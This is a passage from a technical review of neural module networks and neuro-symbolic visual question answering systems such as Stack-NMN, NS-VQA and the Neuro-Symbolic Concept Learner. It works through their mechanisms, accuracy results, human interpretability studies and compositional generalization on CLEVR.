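Most of the modules come from the End-to-End Module Network, with `relocate` renamed `Transform`. `NoOp`, which does nothing, lets a short layout fill a fixed number of steps. One `Answer` module replaces `count`, `exist` and `describe`, and one `Compare` module handles every comparison. These mergers make the steps slightly harder to read, because a person can tell whether `Answer` is counting or naming a color only from the highlighted words. `Answer` also always receives the image features under the mask, whereas the old `count` module received only a mask.

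The highlighted words are also a weaker guide to what affects a module than in the End-to-End Module Network, where a word with no weight had no effect. Stack-NMN's recurrent network processes the question in both directions before the controller weights the words, so the state *h*ₛ at "cube" can also contain information about "right" or "metal". A module with all its weight on "cube" could therefore be responding to other words in the question.

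### A stack of masks

Because the layout is a mixture, the modules have no fixed connections to one another. They pass masks through a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored mask first. Hu and colleagues restricted the memory to a stack so that modules would behave like functions in a computer program, which take arguments and return a result but cannot change the rest of the memory.

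The stack has slots *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, each holding one mask. A pointer *p*, which is a list with one number per slot, has a 1 at the top of the stack and 0 elsewhere. To push a new mask *z*, a module moves the 1 up by one place and then sets

*A*ᵢ ← *A*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + *z* *p*ᵢ

in every slot *i*. The old mask stays wherever *p*ᵢ is 0, and *z* replaces it where *p*ᵢ is 1. To pop a mask, a module computes

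*z* = Σ *A*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

and moves the 1 down by one place. `Find` pushes one mask, `Transform` pops one and pushes one, and `Compare` pops two.

Each module works on its own copy of the stack. If module *m* leaves the slots as *A*ₘ and the pointer as *p*ₘ, the next step starts from the averages

*A* = Σ *w*ₘ*A*ₘ and *p* = softmax(Σ *w*ₘ*p*ₘ),

where the softmax is meant to keep the pointer close to a single 1. The scores for each possible answer also add up over all the steps, with the output of `Answer` and `Compare` multiplied by their weights at each step.

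### Two steps with numbers

For the question "What color is the cube to the right of the large metal ...", a sensible layout is `Find`, `Transform`, `Filter`, `Answer`. Suppose the image has four cells, one each for the yellow cube, the gray sphere, the green sphere and the blue cube. The stack's three slots each start with a uniform mask of 0.25 per cell, and the pointer starts at slot 1. At each step, one module has a weight of 0.9, another has 0.1, and the other seven have 0.

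| Step | Module | Weight | Mask in slot 2 afterwards | Pointer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Find` ("large metal sphere") | 0.9 | 0, 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 | `NoOp` | 0.1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | average | | 0.025, 0.835, 0.115, 0.025 | 0.1, 0.9, 0 |
| 2 | `Transform` ("right") | 0.9 | 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | `Find` | 0.1 | 0.025, 0.835, 0.115, 0.025 | 0, 0, 1 |
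| 2 | average | | 0.003, 0.084, 0.822, 0.813 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |

The softmax has to sharpen the pointer between steps. Applying it directly to 0.1, 0.9 and 0 would give 0.24, 0.54 and 0.22, which is flatter, so the numbers presumably need scaling up first. Multiplying them by 10 gives a pointer of almost exactly 0, 1, 0, the value used for step 2 in the table.

At step 2, `Transform` pops the mask over the gray sphere and pushes one over the two objects to its right. `Find` takes no input, so it leaves slot 2 unchanged and writes to slot 3. The averaged mask therefore keeps a trace of 0.084 over the gray sphere, although it should cover only the objects to the sphere's right. If the highest module weight at each step were 0.98, the trace would be about 0.02. `Filter` would next select the cubes within this mask, and `Answer` would output the color of what is left.

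### Accuracy with and without expert layouts

Every operation in these formulas is smooth, so backpropagation can train the controller and the modules together. If expert layouts are available, an extra loss pushes the module weights towards the expert's choice at each step.

| Accuracy (%) | With expert layouts | From answers alone |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, End-to-End Module Network | 83.7 | 69.0 |
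| CLEVR, Stack-NMN | 96.5 | 93.0 |
| VQA v1, Stack-NMN | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| VQA v2, Stack-NMN | 64.0 | 64.1 |

Without expert layouts, Stack-NMN's accuracy on CLEVR fell by 3.5 points, while that of its predecessor, the End-to-End Module Network, fell by almost 15. On the photograph datasets, where a parser produced the expert layouts, they made hardly any difference to Stack-NMN's accuracy. The End-to-End Module Network had scored about a point lower on each of these datasets with the same image features.

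The 93.0% figure is better than a typical run. In the notes to their code, Hu and colleagues explain that training without expert layouts varies between runs and sometimes gets stuck, so they trained four times and kept the version that did best on the validation questions. *Structure Learning for Neural Module Networks* reports 91.4% from its own implementation. That implementation scored 68.1% on the freely worded questions of CLEVR-Humans, close to Johnson and colleagues' module network but well below FiLM and MAC. Replacing a discrete program with a soft one evidently did not make module networks as flexible as the general-purpose networks.

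Hu and colleagues also trained Stack-NMN to draw a box around the object that a phrase describes, such as "the large rubber object that is right of the small gray cube". Training on this task directly rewards the network for putting its final mask on the right cell. Learning this task and CLEVR question answering together, without expert layouts, raised accuracy from 93.4% to 95.4% on the phrases and from 93.0% to 93.9% on the questions. Modules that learned to locate things for one task were apparently useful for the other.

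### Was the displayed program the one that ran?

A picture of Stack-NMN's reasoning shows the module with the highest weight at each step, the words with the most attention, and a mask. It leaves out the eight other modules, which also ran, so it is accurate only if they had little influence.

Training made the weights very uneven, although nothing explicitly required this. Hu and colleagues measured the weights' entropy, which is zero when one module has all the weight and grows as the weight spreads out. It averaged 0.082 without expert layouts and 0.000075 with them, which they equate to over 98% and over 99.99% of the weight on a single module. But an even split between two modules has an entropy of 0.69, so an average of 0.082 could also mean that about one step in eight was evenly split and every other step put all its weight on one module.

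As a more direct test, the team gave the leading module all the weight when the network answered questions. Accuracy on the validation questions fell from 96.6% to 94.8% for the version trained with expert layouts, and from 93.0% to 90.0% for the version trained from answers alone. Hu and colleagues consider these drops small, given that the network had never trained this way, and conclude that it works much like earlier module networks and not as a blend of many modules. That is a fair description of the whole system, but for at least three questions in every hundred, the version trained from answers alone was right only because of modules not shown in the picture.

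The other version's 1.8-point drop is harder to explain, because on average less than 0.01% of the weight was left to remove. Perhaps the tiny weights mattered because they multiplied large numbers, or perhaps forcing the choice disturbed the network in some other way.

The question may also have been able to influence the answer without going through the modules, as it could in the 2016 systems. In Hu and colleagues' formulas, the answer depends only on the scores from `Answer` and `Compare`. But *Structure Learning for Neural Module Networks* describes Stack-NMN as joining the output of these modules to an encoding of the whole question before a final classifier.

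### The human study

Hu and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers $0.50 per example. They compared Stack-NMN trained with expert layouts, Stack-NMN trained without them, and MAC, whose steps have no names.

In one experiment, people saw a network's steps and its final answer, and judged whether it was clear what the network was doing at each step. They rated 200 examples from each network as "clear" (4 points), "mostly clear" (3), "somewhat unclear" (2) or "unclear" (1). In the other experiment, people saw the steps but not the answer, and guessed whether the network had answered correctly. This experiment used 100 correct and 100 incorrect examples from each network, so random guessing would be right half the time.

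| Network | Clarity (1 to 4) | Correct guesses (%) | 95% interval | CLEVR accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5 | 47.6–61.4 | 96.5 |
| Stack-NMN, answers alone | 3.33 | 62.5 | 55.8–69.2 | 93.0 |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5 | 49.6–63.4 | 98.9 |

People found both versions of Stack-NMN much clearer than MAC. The named modules probably helped, but the shorter explanations may have helped too. MAC always ran for 12 steps, more than Stack-NMN used on average, and some people may have rated it "somewhat unclear" because they lost track partway through.

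People were worst at predicting the failures of the version they rated clearest. The interval for their accuracy on that version includes 50%, so they may have done no better than chance. The interval for MAC also includes 50%, though only just. People reliably beat chance only on the version trained from answers alone, and even there they were wrong on three examples out of eight. Hu and colleagues conclude that their model is "more interpretable" than MAC. The clarity ratings support that conclusion for both versions, but the predictions support it for one at most.

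### Why the clearest steps predicted least

Hu and colleagues suspect that expert layouts teach the network to display a program that people find intuitive. The network is rewarded for imitating these layouts, but "that layout may not actually be how it is solving the problem". Without expert layouts, the network chooses modules only because they help with the answer, so the displayed steps may be closer to the steps it actually uses.

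The module weights complicate this explanation. The version with expert layouts put over 99.99% of its weight on the displayed module, so it followed its displayed program more exactly than the other version did. If the program misled people, the cause must be mostly inside the modules. For example, a `Transform` step might already select the cube, so that the `Filter` step after it changes nothing. The study did not compare the modules' outputs with human annotations, so it cannot confirm this or rule it out.

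The differences in the table may also be largely due to chance. The intervals have the width expected from 200 independent guesses, which makes the scores 109, 125 and 113 correct out of 200. The 8-point difference between the two versions of Stack-NMN then has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, and the 6-point lead over MAC has a similar one. Reliably detecting an 8-point difference would take about 600 guesses per network. If a few people made many of the guesses, the uncertainty is even larger.

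The choice of examples could produce a difference by itself. The networks failed on different questions, and a network that is wrong 7% of the time probably makes some crude mistakes that are easy to spot, such as a mask over the wrong object, while the mistakes of one that is wrong 3.5% of the time may be subtler. This would make the less accurate version of Stack-NMN look more predictable even if the reasoning of both versions were equally visible. It would also fit MAC's low score, since MAC is wrong only about 1% of the time.

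Hu and colleagues also did not report how well people can guess, from the question and image alone, whether the model's answer is wrong. Someone who notices that a question is long, or that two objects overlap, can suspect a wrong answer without any explanation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), a study of explanations for several kinds of model, dealt with this by having people make predictions before and after seeing explanations and counting only the change.

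### Clarity and prediction in other studies

Other researchers have also found that explanations often fail to help people predict what a model will do. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018) tested existing explanations for visual question answering and found that they made neither the model's answers nor its failures more predictable. Human-in-the-loop approaches that treated the model as a black box did help. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) let people edit the input and see how the prediction and explanation changed. Participants still predicted new outputs only slightly better than chance, and the explanations did not improve their accuracy even for linear models, which are usually considered easy to interpret.

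By contrast, *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) found that explanations helped people predict when a system would answer wrongly, and that the explanations they rated as more helpful did help them more.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, examined when people who feel they understand an AI can also predict its decisions. Their 200 participants saw graphs with a highlighted region and predicted how a simulated AI would classify each graph. The researchers had written the AI's rule, so they could control how much the highlight overlapped with the region the AI used. With full overlap, participants predicted 69% of the decisions correctly, and 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI works. With 70% overlap, correct predictions fell to 54%, close to chance, but 40% of participants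 still agreed. Ratings of understanding correlated with the ability to predict only when the highlights were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately. A person who feels that a network's steps are clear may be right, but that feeling is least informative when the explanation is faulty.

The same experiment is a reason to interpret the 54.5% for Stack-NMN cautiously. Even with perfectly correct highlights, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the decisions, and many of the others stayed near chance. People can fail to use an accurate explanation, so poor predictions do not prove that the displayed program was false.

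Asking people to guess whether an answer is right is only one way to test their understanding. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which applies such tests to language models, distinguishes forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output from an input and its explanation, from counterfactual simulation, in which they predict what the model will do after the input changes. Counterfactual simulation would suit module networks well, because a person who has seen the steps for one question could predict the answer after a single word changes, such as "right" to "left".

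## 2018–2019: programs run on detected objects

Most modules in earlier networks learned their functions, so a module could end up doing something other than what its name described without anyone noticing. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) removed this risk from the reasoning steps by writing them as ordinary Python code. Their system, NS-VQA, uses neural networks to turn the image into a scene table and the question into a program, which the code then runs on the table. A year later, a team including four of the same researchers built the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (NS-CL). Its steps are also hand-written, but it learns what words like "red" mean from questions and answers.

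### From image to table

NS-VQA starts with Mask R-CNN, an object detector that also traces the outline of each object it finds. For CLEVR, the detector has 48 classes, one for each combination of three shapes, two materials and eight colors, such as "blue rubber cube". The system drops detections with a confidence below 0.9. A second network uses each remaining object and the whole image to estimate spatial properties such as the object's 3D coordinates. The resulting table has one row per object and takes up less than 100 bytes, compared with at least 20,000 for the feature map that Johnson and colleagues' module network needs.

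An encoder and a decoder turn the question into a program in the language Johnson and colleagues used. Each name in the program calls one Python function. For example, `filter_size[large]` returns the rows whose size entry is "large", and `relate_right` returns the rows of all objects to the right of a given one.

For the running example, the table would look like this. The coordinate *x* increases to the right, and its values are invented.

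| Object | Size | Shape | Material | Color | *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | cube | rubber | yellow | −2.4 |
| 2 | large | sphere | metal | gray | −0.8 |
| 3 | small | sphere | metal | green | 0.9 |
| 4 | large | cube | rubber | blue | 2.3 |

The question is "What color is the cube to the right of the large metal sphere?" The next table shows what each operation returns, first with the correct scene table and then with one where the networks mislabeled the gray sphere as "small".

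| Operation | Correct table | Object 2 labeled "small" |
|---|---|---|
| `scene` | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| `filter_shape[sphere]` | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| `filter_material[metal]` | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| `filter_size[large]` | 2 | empty list |
| `unique` | 2 | error |
| `relate_right` | 3, 4 | |
| `filter_shape[cube]` | 4 | |
| `unique` | 4 | |
| `query_color` | blue | random color |

When the output of one step does not fit the next, NS-VQA raises an error flag and picks a random answer from the possible outputs of the program's final operation. In the right-hand column, `unique` has no object to return, which should trigger this rule. With eight colors to choose from, the guess would still be right one time in eight. Only someone who looks at the trace can tell that the answer was a guess and see where the run failed.

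### Few programs but many labeled objects

Yi and colleagues trained the scene networks on 4,000 generated images labeled with the outline, attributes and coordinates of every object. With three to ten objects per image, that is 12,000 to 40,000 labeled objects. They trained the program generator first on 270 questions with correct programs, three from each of CLEVR's 90 question families, and then with REINFORCE on questions and answers alone.

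| Annotated programs | CLEVR accuracy (%) | Counting (%) | Comparing numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 74.4 | 64.5 | 53.7 |
| 180 | 89.5 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| 270 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |

Johnson and colleagues' module network needed 18,000 programs to reach 95.4%. One likely reason for the difference is that their modules also had to be trained, whereas the code in NS-VQA works from the start, so a correct program is nearly always rewarded.

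The module network, however, did not need labeled objects, so NS-VQA moved much of the annotation work from the questions to the images. On CLEVR this requires no manual labeling, because the program that renders each scene already has a record of every object in it. For photographs, people would have to outline and label the objects.

Yi and colleagues also checked whether the predicted programs were correct. With 500 annotated programs for training, NS-VQA got 88% right, whereas the module network got only half right with 9,000. Some mismatches with the correct programs are harmless. For a question about the thing in front of a brown thing, NS-VQA found the right object and then intersected it with the list of all objects, which changes nothing. Other mismatches may be wrong programs that happened to give the right answer.

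On CLEVR-Humans, the set of freely worded questions, NS-VQA scored 67.8% after fine-tuning when it had 500 annotated programs and 67.0% when it had 18,000. Its best score was about a point above the module network's and well below those of FiLM and MAC. Replacing the learned modules with exact code thus gained little, which suggests that the main limit was the set of operations rather than their execution. For example, some questions ask about reflections, but NS-VQA's table has no column for them and its language has no operation for them.

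The second dataset consists of 10,000 scenes from the video game Minecraft, each with three to six objects drawn from 12 kinds, such as pigs, wolves and trees. The table lists each object's kind, its position on the ground and the direction it faces. A typical question is "What direction is the closest creature facing?" NS-VQA scored 87.3% with 500 annotated programs and 72.4% with 100. Most of its errors came from objects largely hidden behind others, and the programs were usually right. The team also photographed imitation CLEVR objects made from paper boxes and rolls. Without further training, the scene networks recognized most of them but mistook some shadows for objects.

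### Learning what "red" means

In *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) tried to train a model without attribute labels or annotated programs. They still trained its object detector on 4,000 CLEVR images, but these were annotated only with boxes around the objects.

NS-CL gives each detected object *i* a list of numbers *o*ᵢ instead of a table row. The numbers come from a network pretrained to name things in photographs, and they describe both the object's region and the whole image. The whole image matters because an object is large or on the left only in relation to other things.

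For each attribute, such as color or shape, a small network maps *o*ᵢ to a vector in a space reserved for that attribute. Each word for that attribute also has a vector in the space. If *u* is the network for color and *v* is the vector for "red", the probability that object *i* is red is

σ((⟨*u*(*o*ᵢ), *v*⟩ − γ) / τ),

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and σ is the sigmoid function. The constant γ is the similarity at which the probability is one half, and τ sets how sharply it rises around that point. Training adjusts both *u* and *v*, so the meaning of "red" in this system is a direction in a learned space.

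The full formula also contains weights that assign each word to an attribute. According to Berlot-Attwell (2021), *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, a review of such systems, the user has to provide these weights, and so tells NS-CL that red is a color but not what red looks like.

NS-CL handles relations in the same way, except that it joins the features of two objects and compares the result with a vector for "right" or "behind". It therefore learns the concept "right", whereas NS-VQA computes it from coordinates.

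### Operations on probabilities

NS-CL represents a set of objects as a mask that holds, for each object, the probability that it belongs to the set. Let *m*ᵢ be the incoming mask's value for object *i*, *c*ᵢ the probability that object *i* is a cube, and *r*ⱼᵢ the probability that object *i* is to the right of object *j*.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| filter by "cube" | min(*m*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ) for each object *i* |
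| relate by "right" | Σⱼ *m*ⱼ*r*ⱼᵢ for each object *i* |
| exist | the largest *m*ᵢ |
| count | Σᵢ *m*ᵢ |

Programmers wrote these formulas, and training cannot change them. It can change only the probabilities that go in.

Suppose the program for the running example has already selected everything to the right of the large metal sphere, and the next step filters by "cube". With γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, values chosen for this illustration, the step works as follows.

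| Object | Incoming mask | Similarity to "cube" | Probability of "cube" | New mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow cube | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| gray sphere | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| green sphere | 0.96 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| blue cube | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For the blue cube, (0.8 − 0.5)/0.1 is 3, and σ(3) is 0.95. The smaller of 0.95 and 0.99 is 0.95, so the blue cube stays in the set. The yellow cube drops out because it is not to the right of the sphere, and the green sphere drops out because it does not look like a cube.

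To report a color, the system needs a single object instead of a set, so it applies a softmax to log(*m*ᵢ/(1 − *m*ᵢ)). The resulting values add up to one, and the blue cube gets 0.99 in this example. The system then computes the probability of each color as an average over the objects, weighted by these values. The relate operation also starts from a single object represented this way.

If the question were how many cubes are to the right of the sphere, the count would be 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.95 = 1.14. That is close enough to 1, but small errors can add up, since ten objects with a value of 0.05 each would count as half an object. Mao and colleagues note that one can round all the values when answering questions, which makes the system similar to NS-VQA.

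Number comparisons also use fixed formulas. For counts *n*₁ and *n*₂, the probability that the first is smaller is σ((*n*₂ − *n*₁ − 0.5)/0.25), and the probability that they are equal is σ((0.5 − |*n*₁ − *n*₂|)/0.125). Unlike FiLM's precursor, these formulas give exactly one of "fewer", "more" and "the same number" a probability above one half, unless the counts differ by exactly 0.5.

### From easy questions to hard ones

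Before NS-CL generates a program, hand-coded rules find the concept words in the question and replace them with placeholders for their type. The running example becomes "What *attribute* is the *object concept* to the *relation* of the *object concept*?", with "large metal sphere" merged into one placeholder. A recurrent network then builds the program as a tree from the top down and fills each slot with a word from the question:

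```
Query(color, Filter(cube, Relate(right,
  Filter(large metal sphere, Scene))))
```

Because of the placeholders, the parser can handle a new color word as soon as someone adds it to the list of concept words.

Every operation on the masks has a usable gradient, so backpropagation can train the visual part from the answers. The parser learns by REINFORCE and is rewarded only for right answers. The system therefore has to learn the programs and the meanings of the words at the same time, which brings back a difficulty that NS-VQA had avoided.

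Mao and colleagues dealt with this through a curriculum. The first lesson covers object properties, with questions such as "What is the shape of the red object?" The second adds relations, as in "How many cubes are behind the sphere?", and the third uses all of CLEVR's question types. The number of objects per scene also grows gradually from three to ten. When the team removed this gradual increase, the visual part did no better than random guessing, even on the simplest questions. When they mixed easy and hard questions from the start, training did not converge.

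In the third lesson, the team also replaced the random draws of REINFORCE with a search. They held the visual part fixed, ran the possible programs for a question on its scene, and collected the set *Q* of programs that gave the right answer. Training then moves the parser's weights in the direction

Σ π(*z* | *q*) ∇ log π(*z* | *q*),

where the sum runs over the programs *z* in *Q*, and π(*z* | *q*) is again the parser's probability for *z*. This is the exact value of the average that REINFORCE estimates from samples. The set *Q* can include lucky programs, such as one that looks to the left of a cube when the question mentions a sphere. A lucky program fails on other scenes, so it collects less reward overall, and as its probability falls, so does its weight in the sum.

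Mao and colleagues describe their system as using no program annotations. This is true in the sense that it never trains on a question paired with its program, but its training uses CLEVR's programs in other ways. The team told Berlot-Attwell in correspondence that they searched only templates extracted from the ground-truth programs, because searching all programs is intractable. The curriculum also sorts questions by program depth, which requires some knowledge of the programs.

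### What the Concept Learner achieved

NS-CL matched MAC's 98.9% on CLEVR after training on only 5,000 of the 70,000 images, and reached 99.2% with all of them. To compare data efficiency, Mao and colleagues trained MAC and TbD-net, the mask-passing network by Mascharka and colleagues, on a tenth of the images.

| CLEVR accuracy (%) | All images | A tenth of the images |
|---|---|---|
| TbD-net | 99.1 | 54.2 |
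| TbD-net with object outlines | 99.0 | 55.0 |
| MAC | 98.9 | 67.3 |
| MAC with object outlines | 98.7 | 68.4 |
| NS-CL | 99.2 | 98.9 |

Hudson and Manning had reported 85.5% for MAC trained on a tenth of the questions, so the size of the gap depends on how one reduces the training data. The object detector, which was trained on 4,000 annotated images of its own, does not seem to explain NS-CL's lead. Giving the other networks the outlines of the objects raised their scores by only about a point. The team argues that NS-CL leads because it has to learn only what each word looks like in an image and how to translate questions into programs, while the others must also learn how to count and compare.

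Because the concepts have names, the team could test them individually. NS-CL classified the color, shape, material and size of objects with about 99% accuracy. It was less accurate on spatial relations, which CLEVR's questions never ask about directly.

NS-CL can also learn a new concept after its initial training. The team trained several systems on images without purple objects, then gave them 100 images that contained purple. All of them used a question parser already trained on the full CLEVR dataset. NS-CL reached 93.9% on questions about scenes with purple objects, 4.6 points above Johnson and colleagues' module network and 6.1 above TbD-net. Its network for extracting color already worked, so NS-CL mostly had to learn where purple lies in its color space.

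The learned concepts also carried over to judging whether an image matched a caption, such as "There is a big yellow cylinder in front of a gray object". NS-CL did this with 97.0% accuracy, although only its parser had trained on captions. A conventional network trained for the task scored 68.9%.

*FALCON* (Mei, Mao and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of examples needed for a new concept to one or a few. The system can learn from an image and a sentence such as "The object left of the yellow cube is red". It runs a program for "object left of the yellow cube" to find the object. A network then uses that object, and any supplementary sentences such as "red is a kind of color", to place a box for "red" in a space where objects are tiny boxes, almost points. The more of an object's box lies inside the box for "red", the more likely the object is to be red.

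On Minecraft scenes, NS-CL scored 93.3%, compared with 87.7% for NS-VQA. Mao and colleagues attribute the gap to NS-VQA's training labels. Objects in these scenes often block one another from view, so the detector draws inaccurate boxes, and labels matched to those boxes are unreliable. NS-CL learns from answers and does not need those labels.

NS-CL lost most of its advantage on photographs. The team tested it on VQS, a subset of the first VQA dataset in which annotators had marked the image regions needed for each answer. A dependency parser produced the programs, as in the first module networks, and the systems chose among 18 possible answers. NS-CL scored 44.3%, compared with 46.2% for MAC and 43.9% for a plain network that rates each combination of image, question and answer.

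### Keeping the detector's doubts

A scene table records only the most likely label, so a program can give a wrong answer even when the detector rated the correct label almost as likely. *Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changed NS-VQA's executor to use the detector's confidence as well. The modified executor multiplies the probabilities from all the steps and chooses the most likely result overall.

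Suppose the networks classify objects 2 and 3 as metal spheres with near certainty, but give the gray one a 0.45 probability of being large and the green one 0.05. The original system would label both as small and fail at `unique`. The probabilistic version compares 0.45 with 0.05, continues with the gray sphere and ends at the blue cube.

Li and colleagues tested both versions on rendered scenes in which 21 models of cars, planes and other vehicles replace CLEVR's simple shapes. The probabilistic version scored 95.8% and the original 92.8%. They then trained systems on plain vehicles and tested them on vehicles with differently colored parts and random textures, keeping the scene layouts and questions the same.

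| Accuracy after training on plain vehicles (%) | Plain vehicles | Textured vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| NS-VQA | 95.2 | 73.1 |
| NS-VQA with probabilities | 96.8 | 79.8 |
| NS-CL | 95.1 | 76.9 |
| MDETR | 93.4 | 79.7 |

Only the appearance of the vehicles changed, so the lost points must come from perception. The two original neuro-symbolic systems lost more points than MDETR did, a pretrained network without named modules. Using probabilities recovered some of those points.

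On GQA's photographs, using probabilities made almost no difference. The new version scored 39.7% and the original 39.6%, while a version of NS-CL adapted to photographs scored 56.1% and MDETR 61.7%. Probabilities help only if the right label is a close second, and on photographs it may often not have been among the candidates.

### What the written steps guarantee

According to Yi and colleagues, running symbolic programs "offers full transparency to the reasoning process". This is accurate for the steps between the table and the answer. The question can affect NS-VQA's answer only through the program, and the image can affect it only through the table. Anyone with both the program and the table can work through the steps by hand and get the same answer, unless the run ended in an error and a random guess. They can also predict the effect of changing a table entry. If the table listed object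 4 as red, the answer to the running example would have to be "red".

In all the module networks, information could reach the answer in ways that the displayed steps did not show. NS-VQA's executor has no such side channels, so its displayed steps are faithful by construction, meaning that they are the steps that produced the answer. They can still be the wrong steps if the parser translated the question incorrectly.

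NS-CL gives nearly the same guarantee, with two qualifications. Its operations use the scores of all the objects, so a trace that shows only the top object at each step leaves out scores needed to reproduce the answer. Its spatial relations are also learned, so a person can check how the executor uses the score for "right" but not how the system computed that score.

In both systems, the guarantee applies only from the table or the scores onward. A neural network decides that object 2 is a sphere, and the entry "sphere" doesn't show why. The entry may also depend on other parts of the image, because the networks that describe each object take in the rest of the image too.

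CLEVR-CoGenT, where condition B swaps the colors of cubes and cylinders, exposed what such an entry can hide.

| NS-VQA accuracy (%) | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 99.8 | 63.9 |
| Scene networks trained further on B | 64.9 | 98.9 |
| Scene networks trained further on A and B | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| Trained on A, with shape judged from gray-scale images | 99.6 | 98.4 |
| Scene networks trained on ordinary CLEVR | 99.8 | 99.7 |

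The 63.9% is lower than TbD-net's 75.4% and even the 68.7% of an attention network without modules. Yi and colleagues found that the system had learned to classify shape by color. It would record a cyan cube as a cylinder in its object table, and the code would then run correctly on the wrong entry. The last row confirms that the fault was in perception, since the question parser had still trained only on condition A.

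As with TbD-net's masks, no one could have found this fault in condition A, where the labels were almost always right. In condition B, a person can compare the table with the image and see that a label is wrong, but not that color is the reason. The team had to train a separate shape network on gray-scale images to show that. But the repair was easy because the system was divided into parts, so they could replace the shape network without changing anything else.

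NS-CL makes the same mistake when it learns concepts from condition A alone. It scored 98.9% on condition B only with pretrained, frozen attribute networks. If the pretraining images included both palettes, those networks had already learned to separate shape from color, and the score is weak evidence of how NS-CL would handle new combinations by itself.

*Right for the Right Concept* (2020) reports a similar weakness in neuro-symbolic concept learners, which relied on the wrong features in CLEVR-Hans, a dataset with deliberately misleading cues. Its proposed remedy uses explanations with named concepts, so that a person can give a general rule about what should not count, which is hard to do by marking pixels in one image after another. A system that learns concepts from answers alone may also attach words to the wrong things and still answer correctly, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic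 AI* (2025) calls a reasoning shortcut.

Traces are most useful for finding out which label was wrong. In one failure, NS-CL's program stopped because it found no blue metal cylinder. Mao and colleagues checked the scores for the blue cylinder in the image and saw that the system had classified it as rubber. In one photograph, NS-CL answered correctly but had selected a dish when the question was about a cake. An end-to-end model could have made the same mistake without any sign of it.

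Berlot-Attwell credits NS-CL with "perfect traceability", defined as the ability to explain a decision step by step even if nobody can explain how a step was carried out. That term describes these systems better than "full transparency". Berlot-Attwell also notes a drawback, that the operations are fixed and the system cannot learn a new one without a programmer.

Yi and colleagues' claim holds if reasoning is taken to begin once the table is complete. But the networks that fill in the table caused most of NS-VQA's wrong answers on Minecraft and nearly all of those in condition B. For those errors, the trace shows the wrong label but not why the networks produced it.

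## 2018–2020: do explicit programs handle new combinations better?

Apart from inspectability, the main argument for explicit programs was that a system could recombine parts it already had. Johnson and colleagues wrote that a model should understand "person touching a bike" without having seen an example, if it knows "person", "bike" and "touching". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had called this ability systematicity in 1988. Their example was that no English speaker understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John".

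A module network can run familiar modules in an arrangement that never occurred in training. This should help it handle new combinations, provided that each module does the same job whatever surrounds it and that something supplies the right arrangement. Tests between 2017 and 2020 showed that both conditions can fail.

### New pairs of shape and color

The table compares systems trained on condition A of CLEVR-CoGenT, before and after further training on a small amount of data from condition B, which swaps the colors of cubes and cylinders.

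| Accuracy (%) | A | B | A, after training on B | B, after training on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network | 80.3 | 68.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| Module network (Johnson and colleagues) | 96.6 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 92.7 |
| TbD-net | 98.8 | 75.4 | 96.9 | 96.3 |
| NS-VQA | 99.8 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 98.9 |
| FiLM | 98.3 | 75.6 | 80.8 | 96.9 |

Explicit programs gave no clear advantage here. FiLM, which learned without programs, did as well on B as the two module networks. (The 78.8% that Yi and colleagues list for FiLM comes from FiLM's arithmetic on parameters.) On questions about an object's shape or color, Johnson and colleagues' network did no better than the attention network. However, *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) reports better results for one structured network, with 97.35% on A and 83.50% on B. This network follows the grammatical tree of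 the question and produces an attention map at each step.

Condition B is a poor test of whether a model can recombine steps, however, because the errors occur within individual steps. TbD-net's cube module missed a cyan cube, and rearranging the modules cannot correct that. In *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs*, even giving a module network the correct programs raised its score on B only from 72.1% to 72.2%.

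The systems also differed in how much accuracy they lost on A after further training. Training on 30,000 questions from B lowered the accuracy of Johnson and colleagues' network by 20 points, but TbD-net's by only two. NS-VQA, which was trained further on 1,000 labeled images instead, lost 35 points. According to a later survey, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), stronger program supervision and extra training data have reduced failures on CoGenT but not eliminated them.

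### Longer questions

Johnson and colleagues also tested whether their module network could generalize from short chains of steps to long ones. They grouped CLEVR questions by program structure and counted a group as short if its programs averaged fewer than 16 functions. After training only on short questions, the module network scored 95.9% on short questions and 55.3% on long ones. The attention network, trained on the same questions, scored 74.2% on short questions and 64.3% on long ones. A plain network without attention scored 52.8% on long questions, so the module network kept almost none of its advantage over it.

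The programs show what went wrong. One question asked whether there were more matte blocks in one part of the scene than red rubber spheres to the left of a large red cylinder. The correct program has 20 functions, but the generator had learned to produce short programs and gave one with 15, which left out the spheres and counted the cylinder instead.

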